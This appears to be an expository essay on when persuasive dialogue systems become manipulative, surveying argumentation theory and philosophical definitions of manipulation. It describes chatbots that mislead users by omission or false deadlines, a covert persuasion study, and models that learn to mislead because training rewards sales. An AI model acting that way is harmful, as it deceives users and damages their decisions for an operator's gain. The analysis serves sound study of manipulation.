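# When persuasive dialogue systems become manipulative: accounts from argumentation theory

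## How persuasive dialogue systems argue

A persuasive dialogue system is a program that converses with a person to change what that person believes or chooses. Its purpose may be benign, as when a health service wants patients to finish a course of antibiotics, or commercial, as when a bank wants customers for one of its funds. Much of the vocabulary for describing these programs comes from argumentation theory, the study of how people support and criticise claims in conversation. The theory also provides standards for distinguishing legitimate persuasion from manipulation. Manipulation is roughly influence that bypasses or impairs the listener's judgement, though the exact definition is disputed.

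*Domain Modelling in Computational Persuasion for Behaviour Change in Healthcare* (Chalaguine, Hadoux and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of program an "automated persuasion system". Each system has a persuasion goal, which is the claim or choice it tries to get the user to accept, for example that the user should join an exercise class or buy a particular fund.

### Stored arguments and language models

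Some persuasive dialogue systems pick their replies from a store of arguments that people wrote or collected. Others are language models that an operator has instructed to argue for a position. A language model is a program that generates text after training on very large amounts of it.

Chalaguine and colleagues give a short example of a system with a store of arguments. The program first suggests an exercise class. The user objects that exercise classes are boring, and the program answers that some are exciting, such as indoor climbing. The user then objects to the expense. The program asks whether the user has a job and, when the user says no, replies that the local sports centre runs a free climbing course for people registered as unemployed. The user agrees to try it. The user chooses objections from a menu, so the program does not have to interpret free text.

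Four components produce this exchange. A domain model holds the arguments the program can put forward and those a user might raise, with links showing which attack or support which. A protocol sets the moves each side may make at each step. A user model records estimates of what the user believes, and a strategy uses those estimates to choose among the permitted moves. A user whose real objection is not on the menu cannot raise it.

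A language model can argue for a choice without any of this machinery, given only an instruction. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the instruction was to argue for putting more of a participant's money into one of two investment funds. The chatbots in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) promoted sponsored products to people choosing a book.

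The operator can also hide the instruction from the user. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers recruited 3,160 people to a chatbot platform. For some of them, the chatbot was instructed to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever it could without arousing suspicion. Over eight weeks, this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a tiny fraction of the ordinary spread of opinion. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert chatbot had little effect mostly because people seldom brought up anything close to the subject in ordinary chats.

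A persuasive system is easier to audit if it draws its arguments from a store, because an auditor can list every argument it had available and compare the list with the transcript. Nobody can list everything a language model might have said, so a complaint that it left out a relevant argument is much harder to prove. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point in favour of argument-based designs, which can give a rationale for each reply, whereas a language model is a black box. Some systems combine the two designs. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which some of the language models look up arguments, and the attacks between them, in a stored graph before they reply.

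### Persuasion dialogue

An argument is a claim together with the reasons a speaker offers for it, called premises. People often leave premises out. Someone who says that a car is safe because it has an airbag relies on the unspoken premise that cars with airbags are usually safe.

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) uses a running example in which Paul claims that his car is safe. Olga asks why, and Paul says that it has an airbag. Olga concedes this but denies that it makes the car safe, because newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. Paul concedes that the newspapers reported this but replies that they are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then objects that the car's top speed is very high, and Paul withdraws his claim.

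Much later work follows Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's 1995 classification, which sorts conversations by how they start and what they are for. Its types include persuasion, negotiation, inquiry, deliberation, information-seeking and the quarrel. A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinion. Each party wants to win the other over, while the dialogue as a whole serves to resolve or clarify the issue. These types are ideals for assessing real conversations, which may not fit any of them exactly.

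Each party to a persuasion dialogue has a set of commitments, the propositions it has publicly bound itself to. Claiming or conceding a proposition adds it to the set, and retracting it removes it. A party's commitments need not match its beliefs. Prakken gives the example of a defendant who maintains his innocence in court while knowing he is guilty. This distinction is useful when one party is a program, because a critic can hold a chatbot to what it asserted without first deciding whether it believes anything.

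Assertions also carry a burden of proof. Under one of Walton and Krabbe's rules, a party whose assertion is challenged must offer at least one argument for it in the next move. Concessions carry no such duty, so Olga does not have to prove that the car has an airbag if she has only granted it. In *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, Walton separates this local burden from a global one, which the parties set at the start and which determines at the end whose side succeeded. Hahn and Oaksford ask what the local burden adds, since a speaker who ignores a challenge merely risks failing to persuade. Walton answers that a third party may be watching. A jury, for example, will wonder why an advocate made a claim that he cannot defend. This answer seems right for courtrooms, but it is less convincing for a customer who is alone with a bank's chatbot.

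Walton goes on to define rational persuasion, influence by reasons that the listener can examine and reject. One party rationally persuades another of a claim when four conditions hold:

1. The listener does not already accept the claim.
2. The speaker presents an argument for it.
3. The listener accepts every premise of that argument.
4. The argument is valid by the criteria that the parties set at the start.

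The listener must then accept the claim or argue further against it. The conditions require the listener to accept the premises, but the premises need not be true, so a chatbot that had talked a customer into a false premise could satisfy all four. Adding the duty in Walton's *Informal Logic* that both parties answer each other's questions helpfully and honestly would partly close this gap, but that duty doesn't require them to volunteer information. Walton expects participants to share what they know in deliberation, where people decide together what to do, whereas in persuasion dialogue they present only what helps their own side. A customer who thinks the bank's chatbot is helping with a decision, when it is in fact arguing a case, will therefore expect more candour than the rules of persuasion dialogue require.

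Robinson and colleagues tested language models in debates governed by a version of Prakken's rules. Thirteen students and nine set-ups built on three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, all well behind the current leaders) took part in 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting its own. Crowdworkers read excerpts and judged which debater was more persuasive. The nine model set-ups took the top nine places in the crowdworkers' ranking. In the ranking by wins and losses, a human came first, humans held five of the top ten places, and the set-up that crowdworkers had ranked first came thirteenth.

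The models may not have argued badly. The study left each model to determine whether it had conceded, so a model that tended to agree could lose a debate it didn't have to lose. The study also covered only one topic and ran no significance tests. Still, the two rankings differ enough that it would be unwise to use an audience's impression to measure how well a system argued.

### Argument graphs and acceptance

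Rules of dialogue determine who may say what, and when. A separate question is which arguments a reasonable listener should accept once all have been presented. To address it, Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a record of which attack which. One argument attacks another when accepting the first is a reason to reject the second. This structure is called an argument graph, or argumentation framework, and can be drawn with arguments as points and attacks as arrows.

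Suppose that a bank's chatbot has the persuasion goal of getting a new customer to choose the bank's own index fund, F. An index fund copies a market index, so two funds that track the same index should earn much the same before fees. A rival fund, G, is also on offer. Three arguments come up:

- **a:** "Choose F."
- **b:** "F costs more than G and tracks the same index."
- **c:** "New customers have F's fee refunded."

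Argument b attacks a because a more expensive copy of the same thing is a poor buy. Argument c attacks b because F does not cost more for a new customer. The graph is a chain, c → b → a.

Under Dung's test, an argument is acceptable relative to a set of arguments S if S defends it, meaning that for every argument that attacks it, some member of S attacks the attacker. A reasoner can work out what to accept by starting with the empty set and applying the test repeatedly.

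1. Let S be empty. Only an argument without attackers can pass, because S has no members to defend anything. Nothing attacks c, so c passes. Both a and b have attackers, and they fail.
2. Let S be {c}. The only attacker of a is b, and c attacks b, so a now passes. The only attacker of b is c, and nothing in S attacks c, so b fails again.
3. Let S be {a, c}. The test returns {a, c} once more, and the process stops.

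The reasoner therefore accepts c and a, and rejects b. Dung calls the resulting set the grounded extension, which is the smallest set that the test returns unchanged. He also defines less cautious kinds of acceptance, but they give the same result for this graph because, as he proves, they all agree whenever no chain of attacks runs back forever. They can disagree when attacks form a loop. If the only arguments were "choose F" and "choose G", each attacking the other, a cautious reasoner would accept neither, while a less cautious one could accept either, but not both.

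Dung sums this up with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". A new argument can therefore reverse the verdict. Suppose someone adds d, "the refund stops after a year, and you plan to hold the fund for ten", which attacks c. The chain is now d → c → b → a. Nothing attacks d, so the reasoner accepts it. Because d defends b against c, the reasoner also accepts b again and no longer accepts c or a, even though d never attacks a directly. A chatbot whose store contains d can thus keep "choose F" accepted by not mentioning d.

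The graph also doesn't record whether an argument is true. If the bank had invented the refund, the chain c → b → a would be the same and a would still be accepted, because acceptance in Dung's sense is relative to the arguments someone has put into the graph, whether or not they are true.

Real people may not reason like this. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, store their system's arguments in a graph of Dung's type but do not assume that users follow his rules of acceptance. They want to predict what will persuade, and they cite studies in which such rules predicted people's judgements rather poorly. A customer may go on believing b after hearing c, or choose F without having weighed either, so Dung's test should be read as a standard for the customer's reasoning rather than a prediction of it.

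### Fair argument and good choice

Once the customer has chosen F, we can ask whether the chatbot argued fairly and whether the customer chose well. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. For example, suppose F charges 0.5% a year, G charges 0.2%, and the customer invests £10,000 for ten years. Ignoring growth, F costs £500 over the period and G costs £200.

Suppose first that the bank refunds F's fee for as long as the customer holds the fund. F then costs nothing and is the better buy by £200. But the chatbot falsely says that the offer closes at midnight, so the customer signs up in a hurry without comparing the funds. The chatbot has argued unfairly by creating a false belief that prevented the comparison, even though the customer chose well.

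Suppose instead that the refund lasts only one year. The chatbot says so, quotes both fees and, when the customer asks, correctly says that over ten years F costs £450 and G costs £200. The customer still picks F, on a hunch that a big bank's fund will do better, although both funds track the same index. The chatbot has been quite fair, even though the customer ends up £250 worse off.

The quality of the choice is usually the easier of the two to measure, provided that the experimenter sets up the options carefully. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tests a close counterpart of the fund F case, in which a chatbot promotes one of two virtual index funds and one fund strictly dominates the other. The dominated fund is worse whatever happens, so a participant who ends up with it has lost out regardless of taste or luck. In *Evaluating Language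 Models for Harmful Manipulation*, one fund is stable and the other offers higher rewards at higher risk, so a participant who moves money between them has responded to the chatbot but may not be worse off. The final allocation in either experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot argued fairly, and someone has to examine what the chatbot said to judge that.

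## What makes influence manipulative

Whether the bank's chatbot argued fairly depends on what counts as unfair influence, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, distinguishes manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. Coercion narrows someone's options until the only sensible one is what the coercer wants. A definition of manipulation has to be more specific than this distinction, because dressing smartly for a job interview also influences people without argument or force, and hardly anyone would call it manipulative.

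Four cases help to compare the proposals. One is a frightening but true health warning from Nettel's *The Enthymeme Between Persuasion And Argumentation* (2010). A school director who hopes parents will stop smoking tells them how it raises the risk of lung cancer, and adds data on how children perform after a parent has been seriously ill.

Another example is a guilt trip that the philosopher Anne Barnhill describes. A father, Mike, thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. Suppose Mike also tells her that he is trying to make her feel guilty.

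The bank's chatbot makes a one-sided case using only true statements. On the bank's instructions, it tells a long-term investor that fund F offers a refund but not that the refund stops after a year.

Finally, a model could mislead people without any intention to do so. It might test many sales messages and keep the one that brings in the most customers. If that message leaves people believing the refund is permanent, the model has misled them, even though nobody at the bank wanted it to.

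### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

A strict definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses the listener's reasoning would exclude all four cases, because the parents, Janice and the customers all think about what to do. The definition is a natural one, since manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, and subliminal advertising would clearly meet it if it worked as well as its reputation suggests.

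A looser reading counts any non-rational influence on someone's deliberation as bypassing reason. The guilt trip is then manipulative, but so are the smart clothes and many moral appeals that ask people to imagine themselves in another's place. Treating some emotions as part of reason would exclude these appeals, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one would still have to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, which was the original question. Massimo Renzo avoids the difficulty by dropping the idea of a bypass. In his view, manipulators deliberately interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have, and use their reasoning to do it. This fits the one-sided case better, since the only problem there is the material the customer has to reason from.

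Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. On this account, beliefs, desires, emotions and attention all have standards. For example, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Manipulation is the attempt to make someone's mental states fall short of these standards. The account is attractive because it explains why Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, is such a clear manipulator. It covers the false beliefs he gives Othello as well as the unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions.

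By this test, the health warning is not manipulative as long as the parents' fear is in proportion to the danger. The bank's one-sided case is manipulative if the bank wants the customer to believe that the refund lasts. Mike is harder to judge, because he thinks Janice ought to feel guilty. Some defenders of the trickery account judge by what the influencer thinks is fitting, so they would not call Mike manipulative. Others use an objective standard, and would call him manipulative if the guilt is excessive. Only the objective standard is much use for judging a program, which may have no view of its own about what a user ought to feel.

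Some philosophers define at least part of manipulation as pressure, because nagging and emotional blackmail don't obviously trick anyone. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent in 1986, describe a doctor who makes clear that refusing a drug will upset him. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it for the sake of the relationship. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation because it lies between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which is overwhelmingly hard to resist. The guilt trip also lies between the two, but the one-sided case doesn't. Most writers who discuss pressure accept that manipulation takes other forms as well.

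Noggle has since tried to unite the two accounts. In his 2025 Mistake Account, trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces an akratic choice, a choice against one's own better judgement. Janice is a difficult case for this account. She may have cancelled against her better judgement, but she may equally have decided that the trip wasn't worth her parents' distress.

### The dispute over covertness

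Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. An influence is hidden if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". These vulnerabilities include biases that most people share, such as the tendency to follow a crowd, and personal fears and money troubles that data about someone might reveal.

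Their definition requires covertness because people are always under some influence and can usually allow for it once they know about it. They can't do this when the influence is hidden. The one-sided case fits this definition if the customer's ignorance of the refund terms counts as a vulnerability. The health warning and the announced guilt trip don't fit, since neither is hidden.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk uses guilt trips like Mike's as counterexamples. He adds the case of Zaire, an online marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and why companies do it, yet begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

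Klenk also has an argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation has to be hidden, the salesman hasn't manipulated anyone, but he would have if the buyer had been less alert. Klenk objects that whether an act is manipulative should depend on what the manipulator does, not on how sharp the target is. He also worries that policymakers who accept the covertness view will be tempted to educate the public instead of restraining companies.

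Susser and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They suspect that most open guilt trips are covert attempts that failed, and say that manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it. That is a reasonable answer about the salesman, who can be blamed for trying, but it doesn't account for Mike, who hides nothing and gets his way. If manipulation had to be covert, a chatbot could make its guilt trips non-manipulative by announcing them.

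Klenk therefore proposes a definition with two conditions. A speaker acts manipulatively if and only if:

1. the speaker aims, by some method, to get the listener to do, think or feel something; and
2. the speaker disregards whether that method reveals to the listener any reasons there may be for doing so.

A manipulator may know that the listener has good reasons, but would have used the same method even if it had revealed none of them. Klenk (2024) calls this attitude indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation*. He had earlier called it carelessness, but found that the word suggested laziness, and manipulators are often meticulous. In his example, a politician who offers voters rational arguments only because she expects the arguments to win her the election is manipulating them, even if the arguments are good.

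The drawback is that a transcript may not be enough to tell whether someone was manipulative. Mike could reply that his distress is a reason for Janice to stay at home, and that he was making her aware of it. Whether he manipulated her then depends on what he would have said if guilt would have kept her at home without giving her any reason to stay. The definition also implies that a persuasive dialogue system is manipulative if it selects arguments purely by their predicted effect on the user, even when every argument is sound.

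### Gain at the listener's cost

Anne Reboul, who works on the evolution of communication, distinguishes two kinds of persuasion by who benefits. As Garassino, Masia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Politicians vs ChatGPT*, persuasion is cooperative when it benefits the speaker and is neutral or beneficial for the hearer, and exploitative when it benefits only the speaker and leaves the hearer worse off. They use "manipulation" only for the exploitative kind. Trying to change other people's minds is a normal part of communication, so the attempt alone can't be what sets manipulation apart.

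This criterion gives odd results for the two customers who chose fund F. Under it, the chatbot did not manipulate the customer hurried by the false deadline, because that customer came out ahead. But its fair conversation with the customer who picked F on a hunch would be manipulative, because that customer lost money and the bank benefited.

It is also hard to tell from a text whether it leaves readers worse off. Garassino and colleagues counted questionable presuppositions, which are doubtful claims conveyed as if already accepted. For instance, a promise to get a country back on track presupposes that it has gone off track. Texts that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in the role of four French and Italian politicians contained more of these presuppositions, on average, than the politicians' real speeches. This is evidence about a means of influence, but little evidence of whether any reader was worse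 off as a result.

### Concealment, constraint and curated knowledge

Within argumentation studies, Ana Nettel and Georges Roque combine the speaker's concealment with a limit on the listener's choice. As Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, reports their account, manipulation is an intentional strategy with two elements:

- **Dissimulation:** the speaker hides their true agenda and priorities, or the means they will use to pursue them.
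- **Constraint:** the speaker restricts the listener's freedom to choose, which can consist in not fully presenting all the relevant reasons and alternatives.

Nettel and Roque see no ethical problem in persuading people by argument, because listeners who respond to reasonable arguments do so with acceptance and consent.

Nettel explains in an earlier paper why the two elements belong together. She argues that the effect of hiding one's aim is tied to the obstruction of free will, though some theorists regard hiding the aim as the main element of manipulation. In her account, a person being persuaded understands the message, grasps what is at stake, assesses and accepts the claim, and then becomes disposed to act on it. A subliminal message that changed behaviour without the earlier steps would be manipulation, not persuasion.

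She also separates warnings from threats. The bad consequences in a threat depend on the speaker's arbitrary will, whereas the school director has no control over who gets cancer. The director also isn't seeking a hidden benefit for herself, so Nettel concludes that the director manipulates nobody, even when she plays on the parents' emotions. Mike's warning is similar if he really can't help being afraid, but it would become a threat if he said he would stop speaking to Janice. Whether he is warning or threatening her, he conceals nothing, so his guilt trip lacks one of the two elements. The bank's one-sided case has both elements if the customer takes the chatbot for an adviser.

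Breakey broadly accepts this account but thinks that it is too trusting of reasonable arguments. He imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her view. She thinks he would be mistaken to do so, and therefore keeps quiet about them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and gives five conditions for it:

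1. The persuader aims to convince the listener of a thesis.
2. The persuader believes that the thesis is true and rationally justifiable.
3. The persuader knows of something true that the listener might take as important evidence against the thesis.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect this omission.

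Anna controls Bob's conclusion by anticipating how he will reason and selecting what he knows. She keeps an attack out of the argument graph because she predicts what he would do with it. Bob may end up with a true belief and sound reasons for it, so her influence might well not be manipulative on Noggle's account. Breakey thinks she still wrongs Bob, because he hasn't agreed to this and would naturally want to judge by all the evidence he considers relevant. She has also taken over a judgement that was his to make.

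The fifth condition excuses much ordinary advocacy. People expect a salesperson or a politician to present one side, and can look elsewhere for the other. Breakey also allows a persuader who is short of time to concentrate on the strongest points, but this excuse is weaker in a long discussion. It is particularly weak for a chatbot, which can talk for as long as the user likes. Expectations are less clear when roles overlap, as when a car salesperson is the buyer's best friend or a bank's chatbot passes for an adviser.

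The table applies each criterion to the four cases.

| Criterion | True health warning | Announced guilt trip | One-sided true case | Model without intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Only if any appeal to feeling counts | Only if any appeal to feeling counts | No | No |
| Trickery | No, if the fear fits the danger | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes | No, because nobody attempts it |
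| Pressure | No | Yes | No | No |
| Covert exploitation | No | No | Yes, if ignorance is a vulnerability | No |
| Indifference to reasons | No, if the director chose her facts to inform | Yes, if Mike cared only about the effect | Yes, if the bank cared only about sales | Yes |
| Gain at the listener's cost | No | Yes, if Mike gains and Janice loses | Yes | Yes |
| Dissimulation and constraint | No | No | Yes, if the customer expects advice | No |
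| Rational manipulation | No | No | Yes, if the bank sincerely thinks F is best and the customer expects candour | No |

Given this much disagreement, some philosophers doubt that a single definition exists. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them necessary, which an act can have to varying degrees. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it matters more to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that sort of influence is objectionable. This is good advice for anyone auditing a chatbot, because the bank can check and correct a specific fault, such as leaving out the date when the refund ends, without first having to settle what counts as manipulation.

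### Manipulation without intention

Most of the criteria in the table require someone to intend or attempt something, so they don't count a model that misleads by accident as manipulative. This requirement may be too strict even for humans. Marcia Baron argues that a person can be manipulative if they want someone to do something and are reckless about how they get them to do it. In her view, the manipulator need not even be aware of having that aim.

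*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines manipulation without requiring intention. A language agent's communication is manipulative if the human responds in a way that benefits the agent, and does so because their reason was bypassed, their mental state was faulty or the agent pressured them. The paper measures benefit by the agent's objective, for example a higher reward in training. This separates manipulation from error, such as a model occasionally misquoting a fee with no effect on its reward. A model that misleads customers because its training rewards sales has manipulated them.

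Kenton and colleagues accept that their definition is very broad. It covers frightening pictures of the effects of smoking, and even jokes that work by briefly creating a false belief. They would rather know about all such behaviour, including the beneficial kind, and then decide what to do about it.

Klenk defines manipulation in terms of a system's function instead of anyone's intention. A video site's recommender system functions to keep people watching, and it doesn't select the next video in order to show viewers a reason to watch it. It can therefore manipulate them whatever its designers intended. Klenk admits that this view risks labelling too many generative AI systems as manipulative. The risk seems considerable, since a chatbot that has learned to please its users might qualify even when it explains a recipe. Others still require intention but say that machines manipulate in a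 looser sense, or blame careless designers.

### Definitions for generative AI

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulative outputs instead of manipulative speakers. They use "persuasion" as an umbrella term for both rational persuasion and manipulation. Either kind of output reaches users in a manner likely to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The difference lies in how it does so:

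- A rationally persuasive output provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
- A manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the user's autonomy or the quality or integrity of the user's decision-making.

El-Sayed and colleagues quote the definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence, but their own definition of manipulative outputs omits both words and depends on an output's likely effects. Misleading output therefore counts even if it is unintentional, and an announced guilt trip can count too. An evaluator can work from the text and its probable effects, without having to establish what a model or its designer intended.

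The one-sided case is harder to classify. The bank's chatbot gives relevant facts, which sounds like rational persuasion, but El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways a model can alter the setting in which someone makes a choice. Whether a one-sided case is manipulative under their definition seems to depend on whether an omission can misrepresent information. In the fund example it can, because a customer who hears only about a refund will naturally assume that it lasts.

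They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to someone's autonomy or cognitive integrity caused by the manipulative elements of persuasion. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. In their scheme, rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. For example, someone may follow sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The customer who hurried to meet the false deadline suffered only process harm, while the one who ignored an accurate comparison suffered only outcome harm.

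El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because outcomes vary so much between users. Encouragement to track calories may help one person reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. They also argue that technology companies have neglected process harm. Reducing it, they argue, should prevent many bad outcomes, because people make worse choices when something interferes with their judgement. This last point is an empirical claim, and their definitions alone can't establish it.

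### Manipulation for the user's own good

Suppose a health service's chatbot exaggerates the danger of stopping antibiotics early, and a frightened patient finishes the course and recovers. If manipulation must leave the listener worse off, the chatbot has not manipulated the patient. Barnhill's definition suggests a similar answer, because it refers to influence that typically, or probably in the circumstances, goes against the target's interests. This answer has some appeal, because calling the chatbot manipulative puts it in the same category as a swindler, although the patient has good reason to be glad of the result.

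Most of the other accounts give the opposite answer. The patient's fear is out of proportion to the danger, which is enough to count as trickery. Klenk says that parents and well-meaning officials manipulate people when they don't care whether their methods reveal reasons, though he suspects this is often permissible. Susser and colleagues find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers by putting healthier food at eye level, but add that a greater benefit might justify the harm. Renzo argues that even a manipulator who serves the target's own goal is imposing an end on someone who should be free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

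An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this second answer. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may well be right to do this on balance, but it would have been better to find another way of helping her. This would be hard to explain if the benefit had turned the manipulation into ordinary persuasion. It makes more sense to say that the friend manipulated her but was justified, and to judge the antibiotics chatbot in the same way, by asking whether an accurate warning would have worked.

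Breakey thinks that good consequences justify rational manipulation only in rare, urgent, high-stakes cases. One reason is that people tend to overrate their own judgement, so a persuader's confidence that the listener will benefit is a weak safeguard. The resulting belief may also not last if the listener later hears the missing evidence. A patient who learns that the chatbot exaggerated may not believe its next warning, even an accurate one.

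## How argumentation theory judges a persuasive move

Barnhill advises looking for the specific fault in an attempt at influence, but this leaves open which faults to look for. Argumentation theorists have three main answers. Pragma-dialecticians ask whether a move breaks a rule of reasonable discussion. Walton asks whether it suits the conversation the parties are supposed to be having, and whether some standard questions about the argument can be answered satisfactorily. Defenders of epistemic accounts ask whether the reasons justify the conclusion.

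### Rules for a critical discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed pragma-dialectics at the University of Amsterdam in the early 1980s. Its central idea is the critical discussion, an ideal exchange in which two parties resolve a difference of opinion on its merits. They establish what they disagree about, settle their starting points, test the arguments, and finally determine whether the disputed position has survived. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2023), in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, list ten rules, which in brief are:

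1. **Freedom:** neither party may stop the other from stating or doubting a position.
2. **Obligation to defend:** a party that advances a position must defend it on request.
3. **Standpoint:** an attack must address the position that the other party really took.
4. **Relevance:** a defence must consist of arguments that bear on the position.
5. **Unexpressed premises:** neither party may invent unspoken premises for the other or disown its own.
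6. **Starting points:** neither party may falsely claim or deny that something is agreed.
7. **Validity:** reasoning that a party spells out in full must be logically valid.
8. **Argument schemes:** other reasoning is conclusive only if it follows a suitable pattern correctly.
9. **Conclusion:** a party whose defence fails must give up the position, and a party that faces a conclusive defence must give up its doubt.
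10. **Language:** neither party may speak unclearly or deliberately misread the other.

Any move that breaks a rule is a fallacy, whoever makes it. This definition is broader than the traditional idea of a fallacy as faulty logic, and it separates faults that textbooks put under one name, such as misuse of authority. A customer might ask a bank's chatbot why fund F is best. If the chatbot answers "take it from me", it evades its duty to defend the claim (rule 2). If it only boasts about the bank's long history, its defence is irrelevant (rule 4). If it cites a footballer's opinion of index funds, it appeals to someone who is not an authority on the subject (rule 8).

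Ordinary people seem to share many of these standards. In a project completed in 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and Bert Meuffels asked people to rate moves in short dialogues from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). They tested 24 types of fallacy against reasonable counterparts. Direct threats averaged 1.86, compared with 5.41 for their counterparts, and fallacious appeals to popular opinion averaged 2.77, compared with 5.88. Only one fallacy, dismissing a criticism because the critic is no better, scored above the midpoint of 4. But the examples were deliberately clear and broke only four of the ten rules. The project didn't test the rules on starting points and language, which matter most when a chatbot is vague about a refund.

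People in real discussions also want to win. Pragma-dialecticians call trying to win while remaining reasonable "strategic manoeuvring". Speakers do it by choosing which points to raise, adapting to their audience, and choosing their words. A chatbot that opens with F's refund because the customer has mentioned costs is manoeuvring acceptably. Manoeuvring derails when the speaker breaks a rule to win, as the chatbot would if it said "as we agreed, fees don't matter to you" to a customer who had agreed to no such thing.

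A derailed move can closely resemble a sound one. Calling someone a fraud may be mere abuse, or it may be fair criticism of someone posing as an expert. Speakers can exploit the resemblance, for instance by phrasing a threat as friendly advice. Van Eemeren and Garssen report that people judged threats less harshly when the threats could pass for advice, and *For your own good* (2026) reports the same result in China. A bank therefore shouldn't rely on complaints to find out whether its chatbot argues fairly, because customers who would object to a plain violation may miss a disguised one.

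### Types of dialogue and critical questions

Walton and Macagno explain in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* that each type of dialogue has its own goals and rules, so a move can be acceptable in one type and wrong in another. A union may threaten to strike during wage bargaining, but the threat would be out of place in a joint inquiry into whether the company can afford a pay rise.

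People also move from one type of dialogue to another during a conversation, and Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, explains several fallacies as such shifts. A shift may be harmless. Prakken points out that people seeking information may start arguing about whether a source is credible, which can help them get the information they need. Žagar (2018), in *Between Fallacies and More Fallacies?*, sets out Walton's test, which is to identify the original dialogue and the new one, then ask whether the new one serves or blocks the goals of the original, judged by the original's standards. It also matters whether the parties agreed to the change.

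Walton (2014), in *A Dialectical Analysis of the Ad Baculum Fallacy*, adds advising to the list of dialogue types. In his example, a gangster recommends that a shopkeeper pay protection money because the neighbourhood is dangerous, and mentions that the last person who refused had his shop looted. The inference has no obvious flaw, since the shopkeeper wants to keep the shop and paying may well be a way to keep it. Walton locates the fault in the dialogue, where the gangster presents a threat as advice. A chatbot that offers to help a customer choose a fund, and then argues only for F, makes a milder shift of the same kind, moving from advising to selling without telling the customer.

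Walton also evaluates the argument itself using argument schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning that support their conclusions only provisionally. The chatbot's case for F follows the scheme for practical reasoning: the customer wants to track the index cheaply, F is a way to do that, so the customer should choose F. Each scheme comes with critical questions that the arguer must be able to answer. For practical reasoning, they include whether there is a better way to reach the goal and what else the action would bring about. Appeals to experts and to popular opinion have their own schemes. The questions about an expert include whether the subject falls within the expert's field and whether other experts agree. An unanswered question suspends the argument without refuting it, so if the customer asks about fund G, the case for F is suspended until the chatbot compares the two.

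Pragma-dialecticians also use critical questions, to apply their rule on argument schemes, but they are less satisfied with Walton's dialogue types. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2007) object in *The Contextuality of Fallacies* that a "dialogue type" mixes an empirical category, a kind of conversation people have, with a normative ideal. A bank could exploit this confusion by labeling all its chatbot's conversations as sales and claiming that only a salesperson's duties apply. Walton's test partly prevents this by going back to the original dialogue, but the bank and the customer may disagree about what kind of dialogue that was.

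### Reasons that justify

John Biro and Harvey Siegel hold that the point of an argument is to provide good reasons for believing its conclusion. A fallacy, in their view, is an argument that appears to do this but doesn't. Christoph Lumer gives the listener a larger role, holding that a good argument guides the listener in checking that the conclusion is true or acceptable.

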